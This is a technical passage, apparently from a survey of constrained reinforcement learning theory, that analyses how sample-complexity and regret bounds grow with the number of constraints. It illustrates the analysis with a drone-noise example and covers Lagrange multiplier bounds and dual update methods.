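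Assuming that the costs are independent would barely improve on the union bound. Suppose each of 1,000 estimates fails with probability 0.05/1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 4.9%, compared with the union bound's 5%. Strong dependence can make a larger difference. If the 1,000 costs are copies of one cost, the estimates all fail together or not at all, so the true failure probability is that of a single estimate. The ln m is then unnecessary and comes only from the proof.

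### Every visit must reveal every cost

Estimating many costs takes few extra samples, even though it adds many unknowns. In the example there are 1,000 combinations of state, action and step, so 1,000 costs have a million unknown averages, compared with 20,000 transition probabilities. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) makes a similar count for a learner that has to master N tasks with different reward functions. The rewards have SAN parameters and the transitions have S²A, so for large N the rewards are most of what the learner has to estimate. The paper's algorithm still needs only a factor of log N more episodes.

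Estimating many costs adds only a logarithm because one visit to a state and action updates all the averages there. In the algorithms of Efroni and colleagues, the learner observes the next state, the main reward and all m costs at each step of an episode. Zhang and colleagues likewise give the learner a sampled reward for every task on every transition it has collected. They mention recommendation systems, which record both clicks and viewing time for the same recommendation.

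Most papers state this condition only in a line of the algorithm's description, so it is easy to overlook. It is reasonable for a depot with a microphone at every house, but it fails if the operator has only one microphone to move around. Each average then gets only about n/m of the n readings, and the widths grow as √m.

### From widths to violation

A bound on violation adds up estimation errors over K episodes. For one constraint, the error on the n-th visit to a state and action is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and the sum of 1/√n over N visits is at most 2√N. The learner makes HK visits in total, spread over SAH combinations. The sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so it is at most

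$$2\sqrt{SAH \cdot HK} = 2H\sqrt{SAK}.$$

Multiplying by the logarithmic part of the width gives the unknown costs' contribution to that constraint's violation. The other constraints have the same visit counts and widths, so the same bound applies to each of them, including the worst, without summing over constraints.

In OptCMDP, the main term comes from errors in the transition probabilities, which contribute about $H^2\sqrt{S\mathcal N A K}$, where $\mathcal N$ is again the largest number of possible next states. This is larger than the term from estimating costs by a factor of $H\sqrt{\mathcal N}$, or about 22 with H = 10 and $\mathcal N$ = 5. The intervals for the transition probabilities contain ln(6SAHK/δ), which doesn't depend on m, so m appears only inside the logarithm of the smaller term. If we ignore constants, a thousand constraints raise the whole violation bound by less than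 1%.

### Unknown costs with known transitions

The effect of estimating costs is easiest to see when the learner already knows the transition probabilities. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) studies this case, with rewards and costs still unknown. Its example is a Mars rover that moves predictably over terrain with unknown hazards. The rover has to stay within its limits throughout, so the algorithm plans with the high end of each cost's confidence interval, whereas Efroni and colleagues use the low end. Between planned phases, the algorithm runs a safe baseline policy to keep collecting data everywhere.

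Their widths come from the same union bound, written out in full. Since the learning has no fixed end, they give each estimate at time t a failure probability of

$$\frac{6\delta}{SA(m+1)\pi^2 t^3}.$$

Summing the failure probabilities over m + 1 quantities, SA state-action pairs and up to t visit counts gives at most $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$, and the sum of that bound over all t is δ. Again, m appears only inside a logarithm.

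Their regret bound, however, is proportional to $m\,SA\,T^{3/4}$ up to a logarithm, where $T$ is the number of time steps. The factor of $m$ comes from a later step of the proof, which bounds how much reward the rover loses by planning with inflated costs. Zheng and Ratliff inflate one cost at a time, bound the loss from each change to the linear program, and add up the $m$ losses.

A different argument handles all the costs together. Suppose the inflation raises each expected cost by at most w, and some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin ζ > w. Mixing this safe policy into the optimal one with weight w/ζ gives a policy whose expected costs are all at least w below their limits, so it remains feasible after the inflation. This mixture loses at most w/ζ times the difference in reward between the two policies, regardless of the number of constraints.

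Singh and colleagues show that when their learner lowers all m cost limits by chosen amounts, the reward it gives up depends on the largest of these amounts, not on their sum. With the slack held fixed, the linear factor in Zheng and Ratliff's bound therefore comes from the proof, and neither cost estimation nor the algorithm requires it.

### Known costs with unknown transitions

In some problems the learner knows its costs exactly. For example, a learner controlling a transmitter may know how much power each setting uses and be able to read the queue length, but not know how often packets will get through. It then has no cost averages to estimate, and the only errors come from estimating the transition probabilities.

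For a given policy, write $V_i(s')$ for the expected total of cost i over the rest of the episode, starting from the next state s′. It lies between 0 and H. The learner predicts this future cost with the observed frequencies $\bar p$ in place of the true probabilities p, so its error is $\sum_{s'} (\bar p(s') - p(s'))V_i(s')$. One could apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of the m functions and take a union bound, which gives an error of at most

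$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m) + \ln(SAHK/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The alternative is to bound the ℓ1 distance between $\bar p$ and p, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all next states. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so for every function V between 0 and H,

$$\Big|\sum_{s'} (\bar p(s') - p(s'))V(s')\Big| \le \frac{H}{2}\,\|\bar p - p\|_1 .$$

Because the right-hand side doesn't contain V, one bound on the ℓ1 distance covers all m costs and any added later.

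To get such a bound, note that the ℓ1 distance is twice the largest value of $\bar p(B) - p(B)$ over all sets B of next states. There are $2^S$ such sets. Applying the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality to each set, with a union bound over all of them and over the SAHK combinations, gives

$$\|\bar p - p\|_1 \le \sqrt{\frac{2\left(S\ln 2 + \ln(SAHK/\delta)\right)}{n}},$$

and so an error in future cost of at most

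$$H\sqrt{\frac{S\ln 2 + \ln(SAHK/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the earlier formula with S ln 2 in place of ln(2m), because the uniform bound is a union bound over $2^S$ sets of states instead of m costs. The required number of samples is proportional to the expression under the root, so removing m from the bound multiplies that number by a factor that grows like S when there are many states.

The factor is modest for small problems. With S = 20, the relevant sum in the uniform bound is 35.3 for any number of costs. Treating costs separately gives 22.1 for one cost and 29.0 for a thousand, and needs fewer samples up to $2^{19}$ (about 524,000) costs. With S = 1,000 and the other sizes unchanged, the sum is 718 for the uniform bound and 33 for a thousand separate costs, so the uniform bound needs about 22 times as many samples.

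The same choice arises when a learner has to find a good policy for each of N known reward functions. Zhang and colleagues compare a bound proportional to SA log N with one proportional to S²A that doesn't contain N, and Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give a lower bound with the smaller of log N and S. (A CMDP asks for one policy that respects all the constraints, not one policy per reward, so these bounds don't transfer directly.)

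Singh and colleagues also assume that the costs are known. Their learner keeps an interval around each transition probability, with a width of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(T^b SA)}{n}}$$

for a constant b > 1, so m does not appear. They use a limit on each probability separately and not on the ℓ1 distance, but the consequence for m is the same. A lemma then bounds the difference between a policy's average cost in the true model and in any model inside the intervals. The bound is one number that applies to the reward and to all the costs. As a result, their theorem has a single bound, of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms, for the expected value of each of the m + 1 regrets, and it doesn't contain m even inside a logarithm.

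Each constraint adds another regret, so a bound on the sum of the cost regrets is m times as large. The theorem bounds the largest expected regret, but not the expected value of the largest regret, which can be larger. This is because the regrets count incurred costs, which fluctuate from run to run, and the largest fluctuation tends to grow with the number of costs. A union bound over the m costs would add a term on the order of $\sqrt{T\ln m}$, which is smaller than $T^{2/3}$ unless m is enormous.

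They also prove that, on some problems, the sum of the regrets weighted by the optimal multipliers must be at least of order $\sqrt{SAT}$. The number of cost terms in the sum, m, does not appear in this lower bound, so the result is not evidence that learning gets harder as the number of constraints grows.

### Policies that depend on the data

Treating the m functions $V_i$ separately has a weakness. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a function chosen before the data arrive, but $V_i$ depends on the policy, which the learner picks after looking at the data.

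Suppose a depot tries 100 routes ten times each, and each flight wakes a household with probability 1/2. For any one route, the chance that at most one of the ten flights wakes a household is about 1%. But the chance that this happens on at least one of the 100 routes is about 66%, and an operator looking for quiet routes will choose such a route. A confidence interval for a route chosen in advance is therefore of little use for a route chosen because its average looked good.

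This problem does not affect the cost averages. The mean cost of an action in a state is a fixed number. The policy affects only how often the learner observes that action's cost, and the union bound over visit counts already covers this. Müller and colleagues (2023) make the same point about their confidence sets, noting that the proof relies only on the costs and transitions being independent draws from fixed distributions, not on any property of the policies. The problem arises when a proof multiplies the error in $\bar p$ by a future cost $V_i$ that depends on the same samples.

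One remedy is the uniform bound on transitions, which holds for every V at once, including a V that the learner chose after seeing the data. Efroni and colleagues use a version that adds up the widths of the individual transition probabilities and multiplies the sum by H. The result is valid for any policy and any of the m costs, so m does not appear in their term $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K}$. The $\mathcal N$ in that term comes from the sum of the widths, which grows mainly as $\sqrt{\mathcal N}$ and not as √S because the widths are smaller for unlikely next states and very small for impossible ones.

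The other remedy is a finite cover, a list of policies such that every policy the learner might choose is close to one on the list. A union bound makes the confidence intervals hold for all the listed policies at once, even if the data influence which policy is chosen, and nearby policies have nearly the same costs. The width depends on the list's length only through its logarithm, but the list can be extremely long. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are $5^{200}$ deterministic policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 322.

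If the learner derives its policy from a vector of m multipliers, the proof can cover the multipliers instead. This works when the samples being analyzed affect the policy only through the multipliers, for example when a simulator supplies separate samples for each step and the proof treats one step at a time. With G possible values for each multiplier, the grid has $G^m$ points, so a union bound over the grid adds m ln G. For G = 1,000 and m = 1,000 that is about 6,900, whereas a union bound over the costs alone adds 6.9. The confidence width then grows as √m and the number of samples needed as m, which is one way a polynomial factor can enter a sample-complexity bound.

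The cover doesn't have to keep growing with m. Once the multipliers are fixed, the weighted sum of the reward and the m costs is a single reward function with SAH values. When the rewards are known, Zhang and colleagues cover the set of all such functions directly. They divide the range of each value into small intervals, which gives a list whose logarithm is proportional to SAH and does not depend on the number of tasks. This adds roughly a factor of SAH to their bound. In the running example SAH is 1,000, so a grid of multipliers gives the shorter list below about 1,000 constraints, and a grid of reward functions gives the shorter list above that.

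## Does the Lagrange multiplier vector grow with the number of constraints?

If the Slater slack ζ stays fixed, the sum of the optimal multipliers has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of constraints m, even though each constraint adds a multiplier to the vector λ. Several published analyses use only the weaker fact that each multiplier is bounded separately, and they let the algorithm search a set of vectors whose sums can reach m times that upper bound.

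### A limit on the sum

Let $\lambda^*$ be an optimal vector of multipliers and $\bar\pi$ a policy with the largest margin, so that $V_{c_i}^{\bar\pi} \le \alpha_i - \zeta$ for every i. By strong duality, the maximum of $L(\pi,\lambda^*)$ over policies equals the constrained optimum $V_r^*$. That maximum is at least the value at $\bar\pi$, so

$$V_r^* \;\ge\; L(\bar\pi,\lambda^*) \;=\; V_r^{\bar\pi} + \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i^*\left(\alpha_i - V_{c_i}^{\bar\pi}\right) \;\ge\; V_r^{\bar\pi} + \zeta \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i^* .$$

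Rearranging gives

$$\|\lambda^*\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{V_r^* - V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\zeta} \;\le\; \frac{H}{\zeta},$$

where the last step holds because an episode's reward lies between 0 and H. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of $\lambda^*$ are no larger.

The middle expression is the constant ρ for this policy. Efroni and colleagues prove a version of the bound that also covers nearly optimal multipliers. If $\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ is within ξ of the optimum, the entries of λ sum to at most $(V_r^* + \xi - V_r^{\bar\pi})/\zeta$. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024), which studies learning from a fixed data set, gives the same bound in the form 1/φ, where φ is the margin, for any number of constraints.

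The absence of m also has an economic explanation. Tightening all the limits together by a small amount t lowers the optimal reward by t times the sum of the multipliers (the largest sum, if several multiplier vectors are optimal). This rate of loss can't fall as the limits get tighter, so the initial rate is at most the average rate over a tightening of ζ. The policy $\bar\pi$ is still feasible after that tightening, so the total loss is at most $V_r^* - V_r^{\bar\pi}$. The sum of the multipliers is therefore at most $(V_r^* - V_r^{\bar\pi})/\zeta$.

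In the three-house depot, lowering each household's limit from two units to one moves three drones to the field route and reduces the reward by 3/2, which equals the sum of the three multipliers, each 1/2. With m houses, the sum is m/2 for m from one to four, so it grows at first. With six or more houses, all ten drones can fly direct without breaking a limit, so every multiplier is zero. The slack ζ is 2 and H/ζ is 5 in all these cases.

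New constraints can still matter by shrinking ζ. Suppose every flight has to pass over one of m households, and their limits add up to 12 units. For ten drones, the best timetable spreads the flights evenly and leaves each household a margin of only 2/m, so H/ζ becomes 5m. This means m can also enter a bound through ζ, including the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues for strict feasibility. A smaller ζ doesn't always raise the multipliers. For example, the new resident under the three-house depot's field route halves the slack, which doubles H/ζ from 5 to 10. But the safest plan then gives up only 3/2 in reward for a margin of 1, so ρ and the sum of the multipliers both stay at 3/2.

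### Boxes and balls

Primal-dual algorithms often restrict the multipliers to a bounded set, because very large multipliers would make the weighted reward very large. With a single constraint, the natural set is an interval, and Vaswani and colleagues project their multiplier onto [0, U] after every update. The two obvious extensions to m constraints are a box, which caps each multiplier separately, and an ℓ1 ball, which caps their sum.

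Efroni and colleagues use a box in their primal-dual method, with every multiplier capped at ρ. Buckley and colleagues, who extend the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues to several constraints, also use a box, and require only that the cap U exceed the largest optimal multiplier. Write B for H/ζ. With B as the cap in both cases, the sets compare as follows:

| Largest possible value of | Box, each $\lambda_i \le B$ | ℓ1 ball, $\sum_i \lambda_i \le B$ |
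|---|---|---|
| the sum of the multipliers | m·B | B |
| the Euclidean length | √m·B | B |
| a single multiplier | B | B |
| one step's reward plus weighted costs | 1 + m·B | 1 + B |

For H = 10, ζ = 2 and m = 100, the optimal multipliers add up to at most 5, but the box contains vectors with a sum of 500 and a length of 50. The vectors that satisfy the bound on the sum fill 1/m! of the box's volume, or about one part in 3.6 million for ten constraints.

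In the one-house depot, the optimal multiplier is 1/2. If the household's limit is listed 100 times, any nonnegative multipliers that add up to 1/2 are optimal. A box that caps each multiplier at 1/2 also contains extra vectors, such as the one in which all 100 multipliers equal 1/2. With that vector, a direct flight earns 1 and incurs a penalty of 50, for a weighted reward of −49. Any multipliers that add up to more than 1/2 are enough to send every drone over the fields.

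These vectors affect the published bounds. In the primal-dual method of Efroni and colleagues, the weighted score of an action can reach H(1 + mρ), and the same factor of 1 + mρ appears in the regret bound. In the analysis by Buckley and colleagues, the weighted reward can reach 1 + ω + mU, where ω is the size of a small random perturbation, and the number of iterations is proportional to m²U². (The next section deals with how the choice of set affects the regret of the multiplier updates.)

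An algorithm can't simply use the smallest set that contains $\lambda^*$, because it needs room to penalise violations. Suppose a proof shows that the returned policy π satisfies

$$V_r^* - V_r^\pi + R\, \max_i \left[V_{c_i}^\pi - \alpha_i\right]_+ \le \delta,$$

where R is the largest sum of multipliers that the set allows. A policy that exceeds every limit by at most v can earn at most $\|\lambda^*\|_1 v$ more than the constrained optimum. It follows that

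$$\max_i \left[V_{c_i}^\pi - \alpha_i\right]_+ \le \frac{\delta}{R - \|\lambda^*\|_1}.$$

This gives no guarantee if R equals $\|\lambda^*\|_1$. In their version, Efroni and colleagues assume that $R \ge 2\|\lambda^*\|_1$. An ℓ1 ball of radius 2H/ζ is therefore large enough for any number of constraints.

A box does have a use, though. Its heaviest penalty places the full cap U on every violated constraint at once, and the same calculation then gives

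$$\sum_i \left[V_{c_i}^\pi - \alpha_i\right]_+ \le \frac{\delta}{U - \|\lambda^*\|_\infty}.$$

Restricting the multipliers to a box suits a guarantee on the summed violation, while an ℓ1 ball suits one on the maximum. Efroni et al. and Buckley et al. use boxes, but their guarantees cover the worst constraint, for which the ball would be enough. The norm of the optimal multiplier vector doesn't explain the factors of m that their boxes introduce.

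### How many multipliers have to be nonzero?

The bound on the sum allows all m multipliers to be positive, provided that most are small. The linear program gives a further limit, on their number. Some optimal vector has at most

$$\min\{m,\ SH(A-1)\}$$

nonzero entries. The second number counts the free choices in a policy. For each state and step a policy has A probabilities that must add up to 1, which leaves A − 1 free. In the linear program, the same count comes from subtracting SH flow equations from SAH variables. Call it D.

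Suppose an optimal λ has more than D nonzero entries. Each expected cost is a linear function on the D-dimensional space of solutions to the flow equations, and more than D such functions can't all be independent. So there are numbers $\beta_i$, not all zero, with $\beta_i = 0$ wherever $\lambda_i = 0$, for which $\sum_i \beta_i V_{c_i}^\pi$ has the same value for every policy.

To find that value, take an optimal policy $\pi^*$. It meets every limit that has a nonzero multiplier with equality, since otherwise $L(\pi^*,\lambda)$ would exceed $V_r^*$. The value is therefore $\sum_i \beta_i\alpha_i$, and

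$$\sum_i \beta_i\left(V_{c_i}^\pi - \alpha_i\right) = 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Adding a multiple of β to λ then leaves the Lagrangian unchanged for every policy. We choose the sign of the multiple so that at least one multiplier falls, and increase the size of the multiple until the first multiplier reaches zero. The new vector is still nonnegative and optimal, but has fewer nonzero entries. Repeating this step leaves at most D nonzero entries. The sum of the entries is still at most H/ζ, because that bound holds for every optimal vector.

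Redundant constraints need not increase the sum of the multipliers. A constraint with slack at the optimum must have a multiplier of zero. If one limit is repeated 100 times, one copy can have the full multiplier and the other 99 can have multipliers of zero. Now suppose the residents' association of the three-house street limits total noise to six units. The three household limits already imply this one, and the best plan meets it exactly. The old multipliers, 1/2 for each household and zero for the association, remain optimal, but so do multipliers of 1/2 for the association and zero for every household. Adding the constraint has reduced the smallest possible sum of optimal multipliers from 3/2 to 1/2.

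The proof also shows that the number of independent costs can matter more than D. For example, if the noise each of a thousand residents hears is a weighted combination of the flights over three routes, three nonzero multipliers are enough.

Without such structure, the limit is often too loose to help. With S = 20, A = 5 and H = 10, D is 800, so at least 200 of 1,000 multipliers can be zero, but the limit is uninformative for 100 constraints. It also doesn't identify the useful constraints in advance. Projected gradient steps that start from zero raise the multipliers of 100 identical constraints together, so all 100 become positive even though one positive multiplier would be enough.

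### A bound based on the optimal corner

Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, bound the multipliers differently, and their bound does include m. They study discounted problems with a simulator and seek guarantees that depend on the particular problem rather than on the hardest problem of a given size.

The analysis starts from the corners of the linear program's feasible region, at least one of which is optimal. K′ cost limits and S flow equations, all holding with equality, determine such a corner. The corresponding occupancy measure is positive for S + K′ state-action pairs, so a policy that visits every state needs only K′ actions beyond one per state, which limits how much it has to randomise.

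The algorithm samples every state-action pair once in each of N rounds. To find an optimal corner, it first solves an estimated linear program with each state-action pair forbidden in turn, and discards the pair if the value hardly changes. It then tests the constraints in a similar way and discards the redundant ones. Once it has found the corner, it only has to solve S + K′ linear equations in each round.

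The right-hand sides of these equations change over time because the algorithm treats each limit as a budget for all N rounds, subtracts the sampled costs, and spreads the remainder over the rounds that are left. With a limit of 2 per round and 100 rounds, the budget is 200. If the first 50 rounds use 110 units, the target for each remaining round becomes 90/50 = 1.8. This correction prevents small errors from accumulating. Without it, the error would be of order 1/√n in round n and of order √N in total. Jiang and Ye obtain a total error of order log N for both reward and constraint violation.

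Let $A^*$ be the matrix of the S + K′ equations, and σ the smallest absolute value of its eigenvalues. A small σ means that the equations nearly repeat one another, so small errors in the estimates can move the solution a long way. At the optimal corner, the multipliers y for the costs and z for the flow equations solve $A^{*\top}(y,z) = r$, where r holds the rewards of the pairs in use. Jiang and Ye deduce that

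$$\|y\|_1 + \|z\|_1 \le \frac{S+m}{\sigma}.$$

(For a matrix that isn't symmetric, this step generally needs the smallest singular value in place of the smallest eigenvalue. That changes the meaning of σ but not the power of m.)

This bound can be far larger than the multipliers themselves. Suppose ten drones can use route A, route B or the fields, with the usual rewards of 1, 1 and 1/2. One resident hears 0.51 units from each flight on route A and 0.49 from each on route B. A second resident hears the reverse, and both have a limit of 2. The best plan sends two drones along each route and six over the fields. Its equations have the matrix

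$$A^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0.51 & 0.49 & 0 \\ 0.49 & 0.51 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the last row counts the flights. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.02, which is also the smallest singular value, so the bound is (1 + 2)/0.02 = 150. But the three multipliers are 1/2 each, for a total of 3/2. If the noise levels are 0.501 and 0.499 instead, the bound rises to 1,500 and the multipliers don't change. The Slater bound on the two cost multipliers is 1 in both cases, which is exactly their sum.

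The comparison isn't entirely fair, because (S + m)/σ also covers the S flow multipliers. But these don't require a factor of m either. The flow multiplier for a state is the discounted total of the weighted reward from that state onwards. Its size is therefore at most $(1+\|y\|_1)/(1-\gamma)$. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) has a bound of this kind for limits that have been tightened by up to half the margin φ, namely

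$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\varphi}$$

for each flow multiplier.

Jiang and Ye themselves use a Slater bound earlier in their proof. They assume that every state has an action that consumes nothing, so the safest policy's margin is the smallest limit, $\alpha_{\min}$. This gives

$$\|y\|_1 + \|z\|_1 \le \frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}\left(1 + \frac{S}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

with no m.

### Where the cube comes from

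The final regret bound of Jiang and Ye is of order

$$\frac{(S+m)^3}{\alpha_{\min}\,\sigma\,\min\{\sigma^2,\,(1-\gamma)^2\Delta\}}\,\log N,$$

where Δ is the square of the smallest drop in value that the algorithm must detect to find the right corner. (The theorem as printed has an extra 1/N, but its left-hand side is a total over N rounds, for which the proof gives log N.)

In the reward bound, one factor of S + m comes from the bound on the multipliers, which convert leftover or overspent budget into lost reward. Replacing (S + m)/σ with the Slater bound at this step would reduce the power of m from three to two, so that part of the dependence on m comes from the proof.

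The other two factors come from the time the algorithm needs to estimate $A^*$. After n rounds, each entry has an error of order 1/√n, so the errors in one column can add up to (S + m)/√n. The proof requires this sum to be small compared with σ, which takes on the order of (S + m)²/σ² rounds, and it allows for a constant loss in each round until then.

Even here m is larger than necessary, because $A^*$ has S + K′ rows rather than S + m. The constraints that the algorithm discards don't enter the equations, and K′ can't exceed S(A − 1), the discounted counterpart of D. If the proof kept K′, the polynomial factor would depend on the number of constraints that determine the corner, and the other constraints would add only a logarithm, from estimating their costs.

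The logarithmic regret gives a sample complexity that grows as $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, whereas worst-case bounds grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. But it also adds a factor of (S + m)³ and constants that describe the corner. With S = 20, this factor is 9,261 for one constraint and 1,728,000 for a hundred.

The worst-case bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, which Buckley and colleagues quote, grows as $S^2A\log m/\varepsilon^2$. If we ignore logarithms and all constants other than S, A and m, the bound of Jiang and Ye is smaller when ε is below S/(S + m)³. This threshold is about 1/460 for one constraint and 1/86,000 for a hundred. The regret guarantee also requires N to be at least of order $(S+m)^4/(\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^2)$, which rises about a thousandfold from one constraint to a hundred if σ stays the same.

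## Where does the polynomial factor in primal-dual bounds come from, and can it be removed?

When the slack is fixed, the sum of the optimal multipliers is bounded, so their size can't explain the factors of √m and m in the multiplier methods of Efroni and colleagues. Those factors depend on how the algorithm updates its multipliers, which values it allows them to take, and how the proof combines them with estimation errors.

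### The price-setter's regret

Efroni and colleagues describe the dual method as a game between two players, one choosing the policy and the other the multipliers. In episode k the price-setter picks prices $\lambda_k$ and then observes the excesses $v_{k,i} = V_{c_i}^{\pi_k} - \alpha_i$, each between −H and H. Its payoff is $\sum_i \lambda_{k,i} v_{k,i}$, so it does well by putting high prices on the constraints that the policy breaks. Its regret against a fixed price vector λ is

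$$\text{DualReg}(\lambda) = \sum_{k=1}^K \sum_{i=1}^m (\lambda_i - \lambda_{k,i})\, v_{k,i}.$$

Suppose for now that the operator knows the model and always plays the best policy for the current prices. The constrained optimum scores at least $V_r^*$ under any prices, so the best policy does too: $V_r^{\pi_k} - \sum_i \lambda_{k,i} v_{k,i} \ge V_r^*$. Summing over episodes gives, for every λ,

$$\sum_{k=1}^K (V_r^* - V_r^{\pi_k}) + \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i \sum_{k=1}^K v_{k,i} \;\le\; \text{DualReg}(\lambda).$$

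Setting λ = 0 bounds the reward regret, and choosing a λ with positive entries bounds the violation. Any factor of m in the dual regret therefore appears in both bounds.

### Two updates and three bounds

The Euclidean update adds $\eta v_k$ to the prices and projects the result back onto the allowed set. Projection never increases the distance to a point of the set, so

$$\|\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda\|_2^2 \le \|\lambda_k-\lambda\|_2^2 + 2\eta \sum_i (\lambda_{k,i}-\lambda_i)v_{k,i} + \eta^2\|v_k\|_2^2 .$$

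Now sum over the episodes. The distances cancel except for the first and last. If the prices start at zero and λ is at most a distance d away,

$$\text{DualReg}(\lambda) \le \frac{d^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{k=1}^K \|v_k\|_2^2 \le \frac{d^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\, m H^2K}{2}.$$

The best step size is $\eta = d/(H\sqrt{mK})$, which gives a bound of $dH\sqrt{mK}$. Let $R$ be of order $H/\zeta$. If the prices lie in a Euclidean ball of radius $R$, then $d = R$ and the bound is $RH\sqrt{mK}$. If they lie in a box that caps each price at $R$, the far corner is at distance $d = \sqrt{m}\,R$, and the bound becomes $mRH\sqrt{K}$.

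Multiplicative weights is a different update. Write $G_{k,i}$ for the total excess of constraint i before episode k, and set

$$\lambda_{k,i} = R\,\frac{e^{\eta G_{k,i}}}{1+\sum_j e^{\eta G_{k,j}}}.$$

The prices now lie on a scaled simplex, the set of nonnegative vectors with a fixed sum, with one spare coordinate added. The spare coordinate stands for a constraint whose excess is always zero, and it lets the real prices add up to less than R. Its weight is the 1 in the denominator.

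To bound the regret, follow the denominator $W_k$, which starts at m + 1. The ratio $W_{k+1}/W_k$ is an average of $e^{\eta v_{k,i}}$ with weights $\lambda_{k,i}/R$, and 1 for the spare coordinate. Hoeffding's lemma bounds such an average by $\exp(\eta\,\mu_k + \eta^2H^2/2)$, where $\mu_k = \sum_i \lambda_{k,i}v_{k,i}/R$ is the average excess. Multiplying over the episodes and taking logarithms gives

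$$\eta\, G_{K+1,i} \le \ln W_{K+1} \le \ln(m+1) + \eta\sum_{k=1}^K \mu_k + \frac{\eta^2H^2K}{2}.$$

Dividing by η, multiplying by R and choosing the best η gives

$$\text{DualReg}(\lambda) \le RH\sqrt{2K\ln(m+1)}$$

for every nonnegative λ whose entries sum to at most R.

| Update and set | Bound | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, ℓ2 ball | $RH\sqrt{mK}$ | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 |
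| Euclidean, box | $mRH\sqrt K$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| multiplicative weights, scaled simplex | $RH\sqrt{2K\ln(m+1)}$ | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The numbers are multiples of $RH\sqrt K$. Multiplicative weights has the smallest bound when there are three or more constraints. The number of episodes needed for a given average regret grows with the square of these factors. With a thousand constraints, the squared factors are 1,000, 1,000,000 and 14.

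The Euclidean bound sums the squares of m excesses, which contributes a factor of √m, and the distance to the far corner of a box contributes another √m. Projecting onto an ℓ1 ball instead of a box would remove only the second factor. The bound for multiplicative weights depends only on the largest excess. Its logarithm comes from the equal starting weights of 1/(m+1), because raising one of them to a constant takes a total excess of about ln(m+1)/η.

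### The same factors in published proofs

Vaswani and colleagues analyse a single dual variable on the interval [0, U] over T iterations, with a step size of $U(1-\gamma)/\sqrt T$. Buckley and colleagues keep this step size for m dual variables in the box $[0,U]^m$, and their method needs a number of iterations proportional to m²U². This scaling matches the box bound, which gives an average dual regret of $mU/((1-\gamma)\sqrt T)$.

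One factor of m in the iteration count is avoidable. A guarantee for the worst constraint only needs a comparison with price vectors that have one nonzero entry, and these are at a distance U from zero even in a box. Dividing the step size by √m then gives a dual regret of $U\sqrt{mT}/(1-\gamma)$ and an iteration count proportional to mU², provided that U exceeds the sum of the optimal multipliers and not only the largest. (This is a derivation from the bound above, and Buckley and colleagues don't state it. It ignores their rounding of prices to a grid.)

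The rounding also introduces a dependence on m. With one constraint and a grid spacing of $\varepsilon_1$, it adds $(\varepsilon_1^2+2\varepsilon_1U)/(2\eta)$ per iteration in the analysis by Vaswani and colleagues. Repeating their calculation for a box makes this term up to m times as large, so the grid has to become finer as constraints are added.

Müller and colleagues (2024) analyse a regularised primal-dual method and obtain a bound with a term that grows as $m^{3/2}$. A factor of $m$ comes from their step size. The remaining $\sqrt{m}$ comes from the distance between the initial Lagrange multipliers, which are zero, and their values at the solution of the regularised problem. Each multiplier is kept between zero and a cap, so they bound this distance by the diagonal of the resulting box, which is $\sqrt{m}$ times the cap.

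That √m is an artefact of the proof. Let τ be the regularisation weight. Comparing the regularised solution with the safest policy, as in the Slater argument, shows that the solution's multipliers sum to at most $H(1+\tau\ln A)/\zeta$. Their Euclidean norm is at most their sum, so the proof can use this bound instead of the diagonal, which removes the √m.

### From dual regret to the worst violation

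A bound on dual regret becomes a bound on maximum violation in two steps. Let j be the constraint with the largest total excess, and call that excess G. If G is positive, compare with the price vector that puts all of R on constraint j:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K (V_r^* - V_r^{\pi_k}) + R\,G \le \text{DualReg}.$$

The sum on the left can be negative, but never below $-\|\lambda^*\|_1 G$, by the same argument that set the radius of the ℓ1 ball. It follows that

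$$G \le \frac{\text{DualReg}}{R-\|\lambda^*\|_1}.$$

Only the ℓ1 norm of the optimal multipliers enters. Their Euclidean length and the number of nonzero entries make no difference.

With R = 2H/ζ, the denominator is at least R/2, so the radius cancels. The maximum violation is then at most $2H\sqrt{2K\ln(m+1)}$ with multiplicative weights, and at most $2H\sqrt{mK}$ with a Euclidean update tuned to single-constraint comparisons. For H = 10, K = 10,000 days and m = 1,000 constraints, these bounds average 0.74 and 6.3 units a day. If the Euclidean step size is instead tuned to the far corner of the box, the bound is about 100 units a day, which is vacuous because no policy can exceed a limit by more than 10 units a day.

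Efroni and colleagues use the same conversion, but their argument has a small gap. Their theorem requires R to be at least twice $\|\lambda^*\|_1$, but they set R = ρ, and their bound on the multipliers shows only that ρ is at least $\|\lambda^*\|_1$. In the three-house depot, ρ and $\|\lambda^*\|_1$ both equal 3/2, so the requirement fails. Setting R = 2ρ fixes this and changes only constants.

### Where √m enters the estimation term

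A learner that doesn't know the model works with optimistic excesses $\tilde v_{k,i}$ in place of the true ones. The inequality behind both guarantees then gains two terms on the right. One is the total error in the reward estimates. The other is

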